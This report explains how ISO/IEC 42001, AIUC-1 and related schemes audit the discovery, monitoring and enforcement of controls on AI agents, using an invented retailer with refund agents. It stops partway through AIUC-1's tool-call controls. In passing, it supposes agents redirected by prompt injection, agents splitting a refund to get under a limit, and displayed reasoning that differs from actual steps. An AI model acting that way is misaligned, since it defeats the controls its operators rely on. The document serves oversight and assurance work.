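# How standards and assurance schemes check the oversight of AI agents

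## AI agents, their oversight and how it is checked

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through other programs and with some autonomy. Companies use agents to write code, manage email, serve customers and buy goods. NIST, the US government's standards agency, said in its February 2026 notice *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that agents can now work for hours on their own. When a company's agents can move money or read customer files, its customers and auditors want evidence that someone has the agents under control.

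Several schemes offer that evidence. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 leads to a certificate for a named agent. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls, which are measures that an auditor can check. Industry bodies and governments have added guidance, laws and catalogues of controls.

### From answers to actions

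NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the ordinary software that gives the model tools to act with. The request covers only systems that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", which excludes chatbots that only reply. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a test that an investigator could apply to a particular program. The program must reach a language model, run a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and have tools that affect its surroundings, such as a command line or a browser. A count of agents based on this test would include both a commercial coding assistant and a script of a few dozen lines that an employee wrote for their own convenience.

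Agents act through tool calls, which are requests for another program to do something, such as issue a refund or read a file. Many agents send these requests through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024 as a common way to reach tools and data.

A company can filter a text answer before a customer sees it. A tool call may have done its damage before anyone reads the log. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for controlling agents while they run, gives several reasons for moving oversight to the tool call:

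- Nobody may be able to reverse a payment or a deletion.
- Agents can make hundreds of calls a minute, far more than a person can review.
- Harmless steps can combine into harm. An agent may have permission to read customer records and permission to send email, and still cause a data breach by doing one after the other.
- Text planted in a document or an email can redirect an agent (an attack known as prompt injection), so its apparent intention is a poor guide.
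- Agents often hold more access than their task needs, such as a calendar tool with administrator rights over a whole workspace.

Human approval can fail as a check on AI agents. Errico points to research in which overloaded reviewers approved requests as a formality and attackers forged the approval prompts. An auditor therefore learns little from a policy that a person approves every sensitive action, at least until the auditor knows how many requests that person handles and how often they refuse.

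### Discovery, monitoring and enforcement

*Discovery* means finding every agent that runs in or for an organisation, including those nobody registered. An auditor could ask for the register of agents and for proof that someone regularly reconciles it with network records, which show machines contacting AI providers, and identity records, which show accounts and credentials in use. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a working version. A scheduled program reads the activity records of AI systems and looks up each source in the register. If the source is missing, the program creates an entry marked as pending review and asks an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level. It also stores a record of every scan, including those that find nothing, so an auditor can check that the scans took place. The program can find only systems that already send activity records to a place where it looks.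 In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, commissioned by the vendor Strata, only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents.

*Monitoring* means recording what agents do and noticing when something goes wrong. The evidence is a log of actions that also shows when an event happened, when the alert went out and when somebody responded. A complete log with no alerts would help only an investigator after the event. In *AI Agents Are Running in Your Business*, A-LIGN, an audit firm that sells such work, asks "who would notice, and how quickly?" if an agent started behaving differently.

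There is some dispute about whether logs should include a model's written account of its own reasoning. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities), argues against relying on such accounts because the displayed reasoning may differ from the steps the model took. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, would log inputs and outputs, tool calls with their parameters and results, the identity and permissions used, human approvals, and consequences. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in independent checking, but its argument here seems sound, because an auditor can check a recorded refund against the bank's records but has no comparable way to check a stated motive. Even a good log is less useful if an agent works under an employee's account. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations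 Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell AI agents' activity from that of humans.

*Enforcement* means technical limits that stop a forbidden action, or a human's power to stop it. An instruction to the agent is weaker. A-LIGN gives the example of a customer service agent that lacks authority to issue refunds above a threshold. The payment system should refuse larger refunds regardless of the agent's instructions, because an unusual input can lead the agent to disregard them. Errico's specification calls for a check before each action runs, whereas a tool that only analyses logs can detect an action only after it has happened. Under the specification, some actions are always forbidden, and others depend on what the agent has already done in the session.

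The best evidence of enforcement is a test in which a tester has the agent attempt a forbidden action and the attempt is blocked. AIUC adds that staff should be able to pause an agent or revoke its access, and that someone should test whether this works.

### A retailer with 15 agents

In an invented example, a retailer runs 15 agents. Its register lists 12, and staff set up the other three on their own. One registered agent handles complaints and may issue refunds of up to $200. That limit is part of the agent's operating envelope, meaning the tasks, tools, data, limits and approvals within which it may act.

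The retailer has a gateway, a program that checks tool calls against the rules before passing them on. It handles 90% of the registered agents' actions; the rest bypass it, perhaps through an old direct connection to the payment system. The gateway blocks 95% of the forbidden actions that reach it.

Now suppose the agents attempt 1,000 forbidden actions in a year, spread evenly over all 15. The registered agents account for 800 of these. Of the 800, 720 pass through the gateway, which blocks 684. The remaining 316 succeed: 200 by unregistered agents, 80 by routes around the gateway, and 36 that the gateway wrongly let through. In general terms:

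share of forbidden actions stopped ≤ (share of agents known) × (share of their actions that pass through the control) × (share blocked)

For the retailer, this gives 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68. The product is a ceiling because an agent that is refused may reach the same result by another route. It also assumes that no other control catches the unregistered agents and that attempts are spread evenly across agents, which is doubtful. The ceiling would fall to 0.43 if the three unregistered agents made half of all attempts, and rise to 0.855 if they made none.

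Raising the gateway's block rate from 95% to 99% lifts the total only from 0.68 to 0.71. Finding the three missing agents and putting them behind the existing gateway lifts it to 0.855.

The block rate is also the easiest of these numbers to measure, since a tester can submit 200 forbidden calls and count the refusals. To see how much traffic bypasses the gateway, the retailer can compare the payment system's own list of refunds with the gateway's log. For the share of agents known there is no such second list. The retailer can count the agents on its register, but it needs the total, and the total includes agents that nobody has written down. (The figure of 15 is certain only because the example is invented.)

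Searching for agents helps, but Canale and Soulis describe its limits. Network records show an encrypted connection to an AI provider but not which program opened it, and they show nothing when the model runs on the laptop itself. Inventories list installed products, so they miss a short script that has no installer. Behaviour alone is also misleading, because an ordinary administrator's script also holds a remote connection and runs commands.

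Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows machines that combines several of these clues, and tested it five times on 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. It found every agent in most of the runs and raised no false alarms on the harmless programs built to resemble agents. In a separate experiment, it detected an agent that ran intermittently in only about one scan in three. If successive scans were independent, which they may well not be, five scans would still miss such an agent about 13% of the time. The detector also missed very short-lived agents, and agents that run in the cloud were outside its scope. All these results come from a single workstation, so the detection rates would not transfer to a real company, but the detector would probably have the same kinds of blind spot there.

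Organisations need to search for AI agents even when they are confident that they know which ones they have. In a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), 68% reported high confidence in their visibility of their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% of all respondents had done so more than once. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Discovering an unknown agent is also partly a good sign, because it shows that someone was looking.

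### Who does the checking

NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* sorts checks by who carries them out. The supplier is the first party, the buyer is the second, and an independent body is the third. Governments also have a role where regulation applies.

In a *self-assessment* the retailer examines its own agents and reports the result. This costs little, and the people doing it know the systems, but they have an incentive to judge them favourably. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI, think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. In a *buyer's audit* the customer examines the supplier. The retailer might, for example, send its own staff to the firm that supplies the refund agent. The buyer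 can ask about its specific concerns, but a supplier with hundreds of customers will not want a separate audit from each.

*Certification* is a third party's statement that an organisation or product conforms to a standard. *Attestation* is an accountant's formal opinion on a company's claims about its controls. In a SOC 2 report, according to the Journal of Accountancy, management makes an assertion about its controls and a certified public accountant gives an opinion on it. If the engagement covers how the controls operated, the report also lists the accountant's tests and their results. A reader can therefore learn more from such a report than from a certificate, which mostly records a pass. Standards bodies use "attestation" more broadly. According to NIST training slides, they mean any statement that someone has demonstrated that requirements are met, including a supplier's own declaration,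 so a buyer needs to know who made an attestation.

The wider term for independent checking is *assurance*. Under the Australian definition in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), a practitioner must gather sufficient appropriate evidence, measure the subject against criteria, and express a conclusion that raises the confidence of users other than the responsible party. AIUC warns against treating certification as a synonym for assurance. A certificate ordinarily shows conformity with specified criteria, which may not cover the refund agent as the retailer has configured it.

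Certifiers also need to be checked. ISO, the international standards organisation, writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. Its guide *How to become a certification body* recommends that bodies certifying management systems follow the standard ISO/IEC 17021-1. A national accreditation body can then examine a certifier and formally recognise its competence. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated sits above the national bodies and became the single international authority on accreditation on 1 January 2026, according to *Global ACI*, a page published by the international bureau of weights and measures (BIPM).

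Certifiers do not have to be accredited, which buyers can overlook, though ISO notes that a certifier without accreditation may still be reputable. Buyers can check the status of a certificate from an accredited body in IAF CertSearch, a public database, or ask the certifier or the accreditation body. Accreditation does not remove the certifier's financial interest. NIST defines a third party in its slides as having no interest in the transaction between buyer and seller, but adds that it does have a financial interest in the assessment. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and would explore ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

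### What the auditor looks at

An auditor can examine an organisation or test an agent. To audit the retailer, an auditor asks who owns the register, how staff get approval for a new agent, and who can shut one down. To test the refund agent, the auditor tries to get a $201 refund out of it. Even if every attempt succeeded, the auditor might learn nothing about the three unregistered agents. An auditor who examined only the organisation might find a weak registration process but miss that the refund limit exists only as a sentence in the agent's instructions.

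Papers on developers of advanced AI make a similar distinction. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that an audit of the systems around a model can show whether the company would detect and contain a successful attack on its safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. Governance audits cover other questions, such as whether the people with authority to halt a deployment can use that authority independently. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor tests one component and draws conclusions about the whole. A retailer that buys its agents faces a version of this problem because, as AIUC points out, assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a configured agent, with its particular tools and permissions, is under proper control.

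Auditors of company accounts have long separated two further questions, which PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, defines precisely. A control has *design effectiveness* if it would meet its objective when competent people operate it as prescribed, and *operating effectiveness* if it actually operates that way. For the refund limit, the design question is whether a payment system that rejects any refund above $200 from this agent's account would prevent the harm. It might not, because an agent could split a $600 refund into three. To answer the operating question, the auditor needs evidence that the payment system did reject oversized refunds, preferably over many months.

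The PCAOB ranks methods of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they provide. Asking staff is the weakest method and is never enough by itself. Observing the work is better, inspecting documents is better still, and performing the control again is strongest. Testing over a longer period also provides more evidence. The PCAOB's standard also allows a control to count as effective despite some deviations. If auditors of AI agents do the same, a gateway could miss 5% of what it should block and still receive a favourable report, so a buyer who cares about those misses would have to ask for the test results.

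The operating question is especially hard to answer for agents because they change so often. Brundage and colleagues observe that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A new model version, an added tool or a higher refund limit could each invalidate last month's test. AIUC therefore proposes that assessments should record the exact configuration examined and list the changes that require another check.

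### Three questions for each scheme

The same three questions apply to every scheme, from ISO/IEC 42001 to the law:

1. Does it make an organisation find all its agents, including those nobody registered?
2. Does it make the organisation watch what they do and notice when something goes wrong?
3. Does it make the organisation enforce limits, by technical means or through a person who can stop the agent?

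One scheme may accept a written policy as enough for a yes, while another requires test results over a period. The evidence a scheme requires matters as much as the yes. For the retailer, the questions amount to whether an auditor working under the scheme would have to look for the three missing agents, check how soon anyone noticed a $201 refund, and try to obtain such a refund.

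## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying an organisation's management of AI

ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical and electronic standards, published ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*, in December 2023. Like the older ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, it is a management-system standard. Its requirements cover how an organisation sets policy, handles risk and corrects mistakes, but do not specify how a particular AI product should behave.

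Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can apply the standard, according to ISO. The retailer with 15 agents could therefore seek certification even if it had bought all of them. The standard now also has a European edition, which EVS's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, a catalogue page of the Estonian standards body, lists as valid from 1 April 2026. The existence of a European edition does not establish whether a certificate satisfies EU law.

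### Clauses 4 to 10

The compulsory requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which iTeh Standards' *Information technology* and Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* summarise. For the retailer they would mean roughly the following:

- Clause 4 (context): the retailer works out which laws, customers and other outside demands bear on its AI, and fixes the scope of its management system.
- Clause 5 (leadership): senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign roles.
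- Clause 6 (planning): the retailer sets measurable objectives, assesses the risks of its AI, decides how to treat them, and defines a process for assessing the impact of its AI systems.
- Clause 7 (support): it provides the people, data, tools and computing power, trains staff and keeps documents.
- Clause 8 (operation): it carries out these plans and repeats the assessments periodically.
- Clause 9 (performance evaluation): it measures results, audits itself and has management review the findings.
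- Clause 10 (improvement): when something departs from the requirements, it puts the matter right and deals with the cause.

In the risk assessment, the retailer works out what could go wrong with the refund agent, how likely that is and how bad it would be, and then chooses a treatment, such as a cap on refunds. In a separate impact assessment, it looks at how the agent could affect the people it deals with, including whether it treats them fairly. An agent that never refunded more than $200 might still do badly in the impact assessment if it turned down valid complaints from customers who write poor English.

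### The Statement of Applicability

Annex A of the standard adds 38 controls under nine objectives, numbered A.2 to A.10, according to *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, a guide by the training provider RiskProfs. *What Is ISO 42001 for AI?*, by the software vendor Splunk, describes the annex as normative, meaning that it is part of the formal requirements, but also as a list of controls that organisations "may use".

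An organisation identifies its risks, selects the controls it needs and compares its selection with Annex A. It then records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it applies and which it leaves out, with reasons. Every organisation must do this, but their statements can differ. Annex B gives guidance on each control under a matching number, so the guidance on A.4.2 is in B.4.2.

An Annex A control therefore binds only an organisation that has included it, even though the control is worded with "shall". A retailer that buys all its agents might have good reason to leave out some of the controls on developing AI, but it would struggle much more to justify leaving out event logs for an agent that pays out money. Two companies with the same certificate may be working to different lists of controls, and a buyer can see the difference only by comparing their statements of applicability.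 A supplier doesn't have to publish its statement, so the buyer will usually have to ask for it.

### From application to renewal

ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifiers of AI management systems to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB, India's accreditation body, reproduces requirements from both standards in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers seeking accreditation.

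The retailer first proposes a scope, which could be all its AI or only the complaints desk. The certifier must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the Statement of Applicability reflects them. It must also check that the risk assessment covers connections outside the scope, such as shared IT systems or outsourced work. If only the complaints desk were in scope, the risk assessment would still have to cover the payment system the desk shares with the rest of the company.

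The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mostly read documents, including the policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability. They judge whether the retailer is ready for the main audit and decide what evidence to look for. In stage 2 they interview staff, watch the work and inspect records to see whether the retailer does what its documents describe and whether the management system is effective.

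The auditors measure the retailer against both the standard and the retailer's own documented processes. Under ISO/IEC 42006, they aim to determine whether the management system is effective, whether the retailer has achieved the objectives it set for the system, and whether it has identified the controls that its risk assessment makes necessary. They do not audit compliance with the law, according to a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1.

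If the certifier grants the certificate, it returns for a smaller surveillance audit in each of the next two years. The first must take place within 12 months of the decision. A recertification audit follows in the third year, before the certificate expires, and the cycle starts again.

AI agents can change a lot in the year between audits. The retailer must tell its certifier "without delay" about matters that may affect the management system's capability to meet the standard, such as changes of ownership or major changes to processes. It would probably not have to report giving an existing agent a new tool or raising a refund limit from $200 to $500. An agent that staff set up the week after an audit could run for most of a year before an auditor had a chance to see it.

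Audits may also be too short for companies that run many agents. The annex on audit time in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 first lists the number of people involved in AI life cycle processes, then factors for adjusting the time. If headcount sets the starting point, a company where three people run a hundred agents would start with a short audit. The certifier must also consider complexity and risk when setting the time, which should partly correct for this.

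### Rules for the certifiers

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, in July 2025, about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 itself (ISO, 2025). Some certifiers were already working by then. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, MHM Advisory, while the rules were still in draft, and was moving it to the final text by September 2025. The US accreditation body, ANAB, includes the new rules among its requirements (ANAB, *ISO/IEC 42001*). A buyer who is shown a certificate from before mid-2025 might ask which rules the certifier was following.

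Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Auditors also need previous experience auditing management systems and at least 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems. The team leader must have experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period of up to two years after the year of publication, which would run to the end of 2027, experience of three information-security audits can replace the three AI audits.

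The required year of AI work need not have involved agents. The team as a whole must be competent to cover the scope, and the certifier defines the technical areas this involves. The examples in ISO/IEC 42006 are fields such as computer vision and natural language processing, and applications such as fraud detection. They don't include agents, but a certifier could treat agents as a separate area.

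To stay independent, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits. It also may not recommend specific solutions. For example, an auditor who saw that the refund limit existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions could record this as a problem, but could not tell the retailer to buy a particular gateway. Certifiers may not outsource the audits, and must have insurance or something equivalent against their own failures.

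Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client has to keep any relevant information, including records of how well controls work, confidential from the auditors. If the auditors need that information to do an adequate job, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access. Agent logs seem likely to raise this problem, since they can contain customers' messages and payment details.

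All this applies only to accredited certifiers. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, from the British standards body BSI, presents compliance with ISO/IEC 42006 as now necessary, but no accreditation body checks whether an unaccredited certifier complies. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory, whom Sartoretto quotes, warns against cheap certificates from unaccredited firms. The warning is reasonable, although Costa sells accredited certificates himself.

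### The controls that bear on agents

Free summaries of Annex A sometimes give controls the wrong titles, and one such mistake is important for agents. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* calls control A.4.2 "AI system inventory and documentation", which suggests that the standard devotes a control to finding and listing AI systems. NIST's crosswalk between its AI risk framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 gives the title as "Resource documentation". The neighbouring controls cover data, tools, computing and people.

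NIST's framework does call for an inventory of AI systems. The crosswalk links that item to these five resource controls, so they were apparently the nearest match NIST could find. The match isn't very close, because an organisation can document the data, tools and staff behind every AI system it knows about without looking for others.

Control A.6.2.6 covers operation and monitoring. *AI system operation and monitoring*, a guide to the control by the consultancy AvISO, gives its wording: the organisation should define and document what the ongoing operation of an AI system needs, including at least system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support. NIST also links this control to shutting AI systems down safely, which could mean withdrawing the credentials of an agent that nobody uses any more.

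A.6.2.8 covers event logs. According to AvISO's *AI system recording of event logs*, the organisation decides in which phases of a system's life to log events, but should do so at least whenever the system is in use. AvISO mixes the standard's wording with its own, but *AI system recording of event logs* from ISMS.online, a compliance software vendor, also says that the organisation chooses the phases. The guidance suggests that logs can include the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the range of its intended operation. The organisation should retain the logs for as long as the intended use requires, within its retention policy and any legal requirements.

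The two remaining groups of controls cover use and suppliers. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, summarises them. Under A.9 an organisation defines objectives and processes for responsible use, and must use the AI system as intended. Under A.10 it allocates responsibilities along its supply chain and ensures that its use of suppliers' AI fits its own approach. If a supplier built the refund agent, the contract or a similar document should settle who sets the refund limit, who watches the logs and who tells whom when something goes wrong. The IAPP calls the standard "light on detail".

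### An audit of the retailer

As worded, the resource controls do not explicitly require the retailer to search for its three unregistered agents. Its documents could be complete and correct for the 12 agents it knows about.

An auditor who wanted to pursue the matter would have to rely on more general duties. The retailer has to assess the risks of its AI, and it can't assess agents it doesn't know exist. If the scope covers all the retailer's AI, the auditor can fairly ask how the retailer knows the register is complete, and treat a poor answer as a weakness in the risk assessment. The Standards Council of Canada concluded from a pilot of such audits that AI inventories were needed, which gives some support for asking. If the scope covers only the complaints desk, the three agents would probably never come up unless one of them was connected to it.

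Whether the auditor actually meets an unregistered agent depends on how they choose what to examine. An auditor who picks five agents from the register will never find one. Suppose instead that each of the 15 agents works in a different department, that the auditor visits five of those departments at random, and that staff there show the auditor every agent they use. There are 3,003 ways to choose five departments out of 15, and 792 of them include only registered agents. The chance of meeting at least one of the three others is then:

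1 − 792/3,003 ≈ 0.74

The real chance would be lower, because people who set up an agent without permission may not mention it. But the difference between zero and about 0.74 comes entirely from the auditor's method, and the rules on scope do not require an auditor to start anywhere but the register.

The text is firmer on monitoring. If the retailer has included A.6.2.8 in its Statement of Applicability, it must keep some log running whenever the refund agent is in use. AIUC recommends a detailed record of tool calls, which would go well beyond the standard's guidance. A simpler log could record a $201 refund as an output outside the intended range, provided the retailer has written down $200 as the limit and chosen to log such outputs.

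The retailer decides how soon an error must be noticed. Suppose the auditor finds an oversized refund that has gone unnoticed in the log for a week. If the retailer's procedure requires a daily review of the log, the auditor can record a failure against that procedure. If it requires only a quarterly review, the week's delay is allowed, and the auditor would have to argue that a quarterly review is too slow for the risk.

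None of these controls requires a technical block at $200. A.9 comes closest, because the limit is part of the agent's intended use, but the retailer decides how to keep the agent within it. The audit therefore depends on the retailer's own documents. If its risk treatment plan says that the payment system rejects larger refunds, the auditor can check the settings and look for rejected requests, but if the plan is to instruct the agent, the auditor can check that the instruction exists.

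An auditor could go further and conclude that an instruction is not enough. One objective of the audit is to ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls, and an auditor who knows how easily an unusual input can lead an agent to disregard its instructions might well record a finding. Another auditor, whose year of AI work was in image recognition, might accept the instruction. The text gives little ground for overruling either, and these controls do not explicitly require an auditor to test whether the agent can be made to issue a $201 refund.

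### A certificate for a chatbot

A certificate covers only what is in its scope, and the scope can be narrow. On 1 September 2026, CMiC (2026), which makes business software for construction companies, announced that Schellman, an accredited firm, had certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001. According to the announcement, the certification covers AL, an "analytics and reporting chatbot" within CMiC's NEXUS platform.

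The platform also contains AI agents that, according to the same announcement, reconcile accounts, match purchase orders and assign costs to codes. Eight days later CMiC (2026) announced several more, including one that creates job-cost transactions and another that guides users through job setup, budgets and billing contracts. These agents can change a customer's financial records. CMiC describes AL as answering questions about data and producing reports. If that is all it does, it would fall outside NIST's description of an agent system.

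CMiC may well manage its agents through the same processes as its chatbot. It describes access controls and audit logging for all the AI features in NEXUS. But this description is the company's own, and the certificate coverage it announced does not include the agents. A construction firm that wanted independent evidence about the agent that posts transactions would have to ask whether the certificate's scope includes that agent and, if not, whether CMiC plans to extend the scope.

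The announcement could mislead a hurried buyer because it refers to CMiC's "certified AI chatbot", although Schellman certified the management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to forbid their clients from referring to a certificate in a way that implies a product is certified, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. Schellman is responsible for judging whether the phrase implies that the chatbot is certified.

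Buyers can check a supplier's press release against the scope of its certificate, which the certifier must normally give to anyone who asks. The certificate also identifies the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, so a buyer who gets a statement from the supplier can check that it is the right version.

### The case for the standard, and the main objection

The best argument for ISO/IEC 42001 is that it makes an organisation assign responsibility for its AI and keep doing so. Sartoretto contrasts assessing a single tool with following the standard, which requires policy, roles, risk controls and continual improvement for whatever AI an organisation builds, buys or deploys. A tester might find a single fault in one agent, such as that the refund agent can be talked into paying $201. A company with a working management system should then have someone responsible for the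 fault, a procedure for finding its cause, and managers who later ask whether other agents have it too.

General requirements also stay useful as technology changes. The standard came out the year before MCP, but it still requires a company that connects an agent to its payment system through MCP to assess the risk. A list of approved security settings for the AI products of 2023 would be of little use now.

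Critics object that an organisation can meet every requirement while its agents misbehave, because nobody has to test the agents. They are largely right. Auditors assess agents through the organisation's records, so a retailer with tidy records could still have an agent that splits a $600 refund into three to stay under its refund limit. The standard's lack of detail also makes the result depend heavily on the auditor, since one might accept a refund limit that another would reject.

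Defenders can reply that the certificate was never meant to be a product test, and that other schemes can build on it. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) allows a separate product certification scheme to use the management certificate to avoid repeating checks. The Canadian pilot tried something similar, with one track for the organisation's management and another for reviews of particular AI products and services. It concluded that the standard is "intentionally general" and that in higher-risk settings it needs a companion scheme with testable criteria and sampling rules, like those in forestry and food safety.

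Another reply, which gets less attention, is that auditors do have to look at effectiveness, and an audit team must be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed. If oversized refunds appear in the retailer's records, a competent team should trace them to the missing technical limit. But this works only after the agent has misbehaved, and only if somebody logged the misbehaviour.

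These replies justify the standard fairly well as one part of a larger set of checks, but less well for a buyer who has only the certificate. The scope of the audit is a more awkward problem. The main advantage of auditing an organisation rather than an agent is that the auditor may notice what the organisation has overlooked, such as three agents missing from a register, but this depends on a wide scope. The organisation proposes the scope itself, and a company that has only its management of a single chatbot certified gives up most of this advantage, while a buyer still learns little from the certificate about how the chatbot behaves.

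## AIUC-1: certifying a named AI agent

AIUC-1 is a standard for individual AI agents. A company chooses which of its agents to submit, and an audit firm checks the controls around them. AIUC, which wrote the standard, tests how the agents behave and issues the certificate. A buyer who wants to know whether a supplier's refund agent can be persuaded to exceed its refund limit can learn more from an AIUC-1 certificate than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 auditors may never test the agent.

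AIUC, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched the standard in 2025 and also sells insurance for AI agents. Its founders are Rune Kvist, one of Anthropic's first employees, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR, which researches AI safety. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* puts the company's funding so far at about €47 million. Schellman (2026), the audit firm that certified CMiC, lists the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE as partners in developing the standard.

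### Fifty-one requirements in six groups

AIUC annexed the 15 July 2026 release of the requirements and controls to its submission to the Financial Stability Board. The release has 51 live requirements and two more marked as retired because AIUC merged them into others earlier in the year.

| Group | Requirements | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| A. Data and privacy | 8 | Use of customer data, agents' access to data, leaks of personal data and passwords |
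| B. Security | 10 | Attacks on the agent, unauthorised actions, staff access |
| C. Safety | 12 | Risk categories, testing before release, harmful or off-topic outputs, human review |
| D. Reliability | 4 | Invented answers, tool calls |
| E. Accountability | 15 | Plans for failures, approval of changes, suppliers, logs, disclosure |
| F. Society | 2 | Misuse for cyberattacks or for weapons of mass harm |

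Each requirement briefly states its aim, then lists controls that a company "should" have and, usually, others that it "may" have, most with examples. Companies can therefore meet the same requirement in different ways. Six requirements (B001, C010, C011, C012, D002 and D004) concern outside testing of the agent. Companies show that they meet others through documents. For the two requirements in group F, a company should have the results of tests that the developer of the underlying model ran, but these results give little information about the agent built on that model.

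According to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, the standard is updated quarterly (Sensiba, 2026). On that schedule, the next release would come in mid-October 2026, and two suppliers certified a few months apart may have met slightly different requirements.

### What a company can leave out

Some requirements do not apply to every agent. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, says the controls are scoped to each agent's capabilities. An agent that never writes code would presumably not need the controls on generated code.

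Other requirements are optional even where they apply. AIUC's submission describes three as optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007), letting users give feedback and intervene (C009), and running a quality management system (E013). It also says a company may select ongoing monitoring across risk categories (C008) and system documentation (E017). AIUC publishes each requirement's designation in an online registry.

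A company can also leave out individual controls within a requirement. The submission labels three of these controls "supplemental", and all three involve people: escalating risky content to a reviewer (C005.2), running a review process for flagged outputs (C007.3), and approving sensitive tool calls (D003.4). The control text uses "may" for all three. If AIUC uses "may" consistently, a unique identity for each agent and a complete record of its steps are also optional.

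Some of this flexibility makes sense, since an agent that only looks up delivery dates hardly needs a person to approve its tool calls. But two certified refund agents could differ in whether anyone reviews suspicious refunds, and a buyer would have to ask each supplier which optional controls it chose.

### From scoping to certificate

Certification begins with scoping. Sigman, a manager at Schellman, writes in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that companies with several agents typically start with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. The retailer would probably start with its refund agent.

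AIUC's team then compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard and helps the company close the gaps, including technical ones. Next, AIUC tests the agent against attacks and other difficult scenarios. The audit comes last. Sigman says the process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations, while Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide, gives four to ten.

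Auditors examine production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba. They send their report to AIUC, which decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate is valid for 12 months if technical tests take place at least every three months.

AIUC-1 tests are three months apart, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor normally returns once a year, so AIUC-1 gives an outsider more chances to notice that an agent has changed. A change made the day after a test could still run for three months before the next one, and in the meantime the company relies on its own procedures. E004 requires it to decide which changes need formal approval. The examples given are a different model, a material change to the agent's main instructions, and the addition or removal of safeguards, but not a new tool. C002 requires the company to test changes that need approval before releasing them. Neither requirement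 obliges it to bring AIUC back early.

AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas for ISO/IEC 42001 a national body that did not write the standard checks the certifiers. Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer, audited the customer service platform Cresta while AIUC observed, and announced full accreditation in November, describing itself as one of only a few accredited firms. BSI also advertises the certification in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

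### Limits on data and actions

Under requirement A003, a company should limit an agent to information relevant to its task, taking account of the user's role and the context. The refund agent might be able to open the disputed order but not the customer's full purchase history.

The identity controls in A003 are all optional (listed under "may"). They include giving each agent an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, granting permissions for a single subtask, and preventing one agent from silently inheriting another's higher permissions. A company could apparently get an agent certified even if it works under an employee's account. The standard is weaker on this point than AIUC's advice to financial regulators, which recommends a unique identity for every agent.

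B006 covers actions beyond the agent's authority. A company should use technical restrictions, such as gateway rules, to confine the agent to approved services and MCP servers. It should also monitor for violations and raise an alert when the agent oversteps. Optional additions include running the agent's code in a sealed environment, checking whether a tool's MCP definition has changed since the company approved it, and checking each tool call against policy before it runs. The last of these is central to Errico's specification.

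D003 partly makes up for this, because it applies to the tool calls themselves. A company should:

- restrict calls to approved functions and validate them, for example by checking their parameters before they run
- enforce rate limits and caps on transactions
- monitor and log the calls.

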